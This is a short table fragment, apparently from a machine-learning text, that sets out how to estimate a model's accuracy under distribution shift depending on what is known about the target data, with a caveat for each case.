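| Target known, no labels, same classes as the source | Check the agreement line; use source accuracy if it fits well, and otherwise label a sample | Networks may share confident errors |
| Target known, no labels, new classes | Use a suite from the same field until some labels are available | The suite may not represent the task |
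| Target unknown, field known | Use a field suite and hold out whole sites, such as hospitals or camera locations | Few sites give a noisy estimate |
| Target and field unknown | Use several dissimilar datasets, fix the combination rule in advance and leave each dataset out in turn | The target may resemble none of them |
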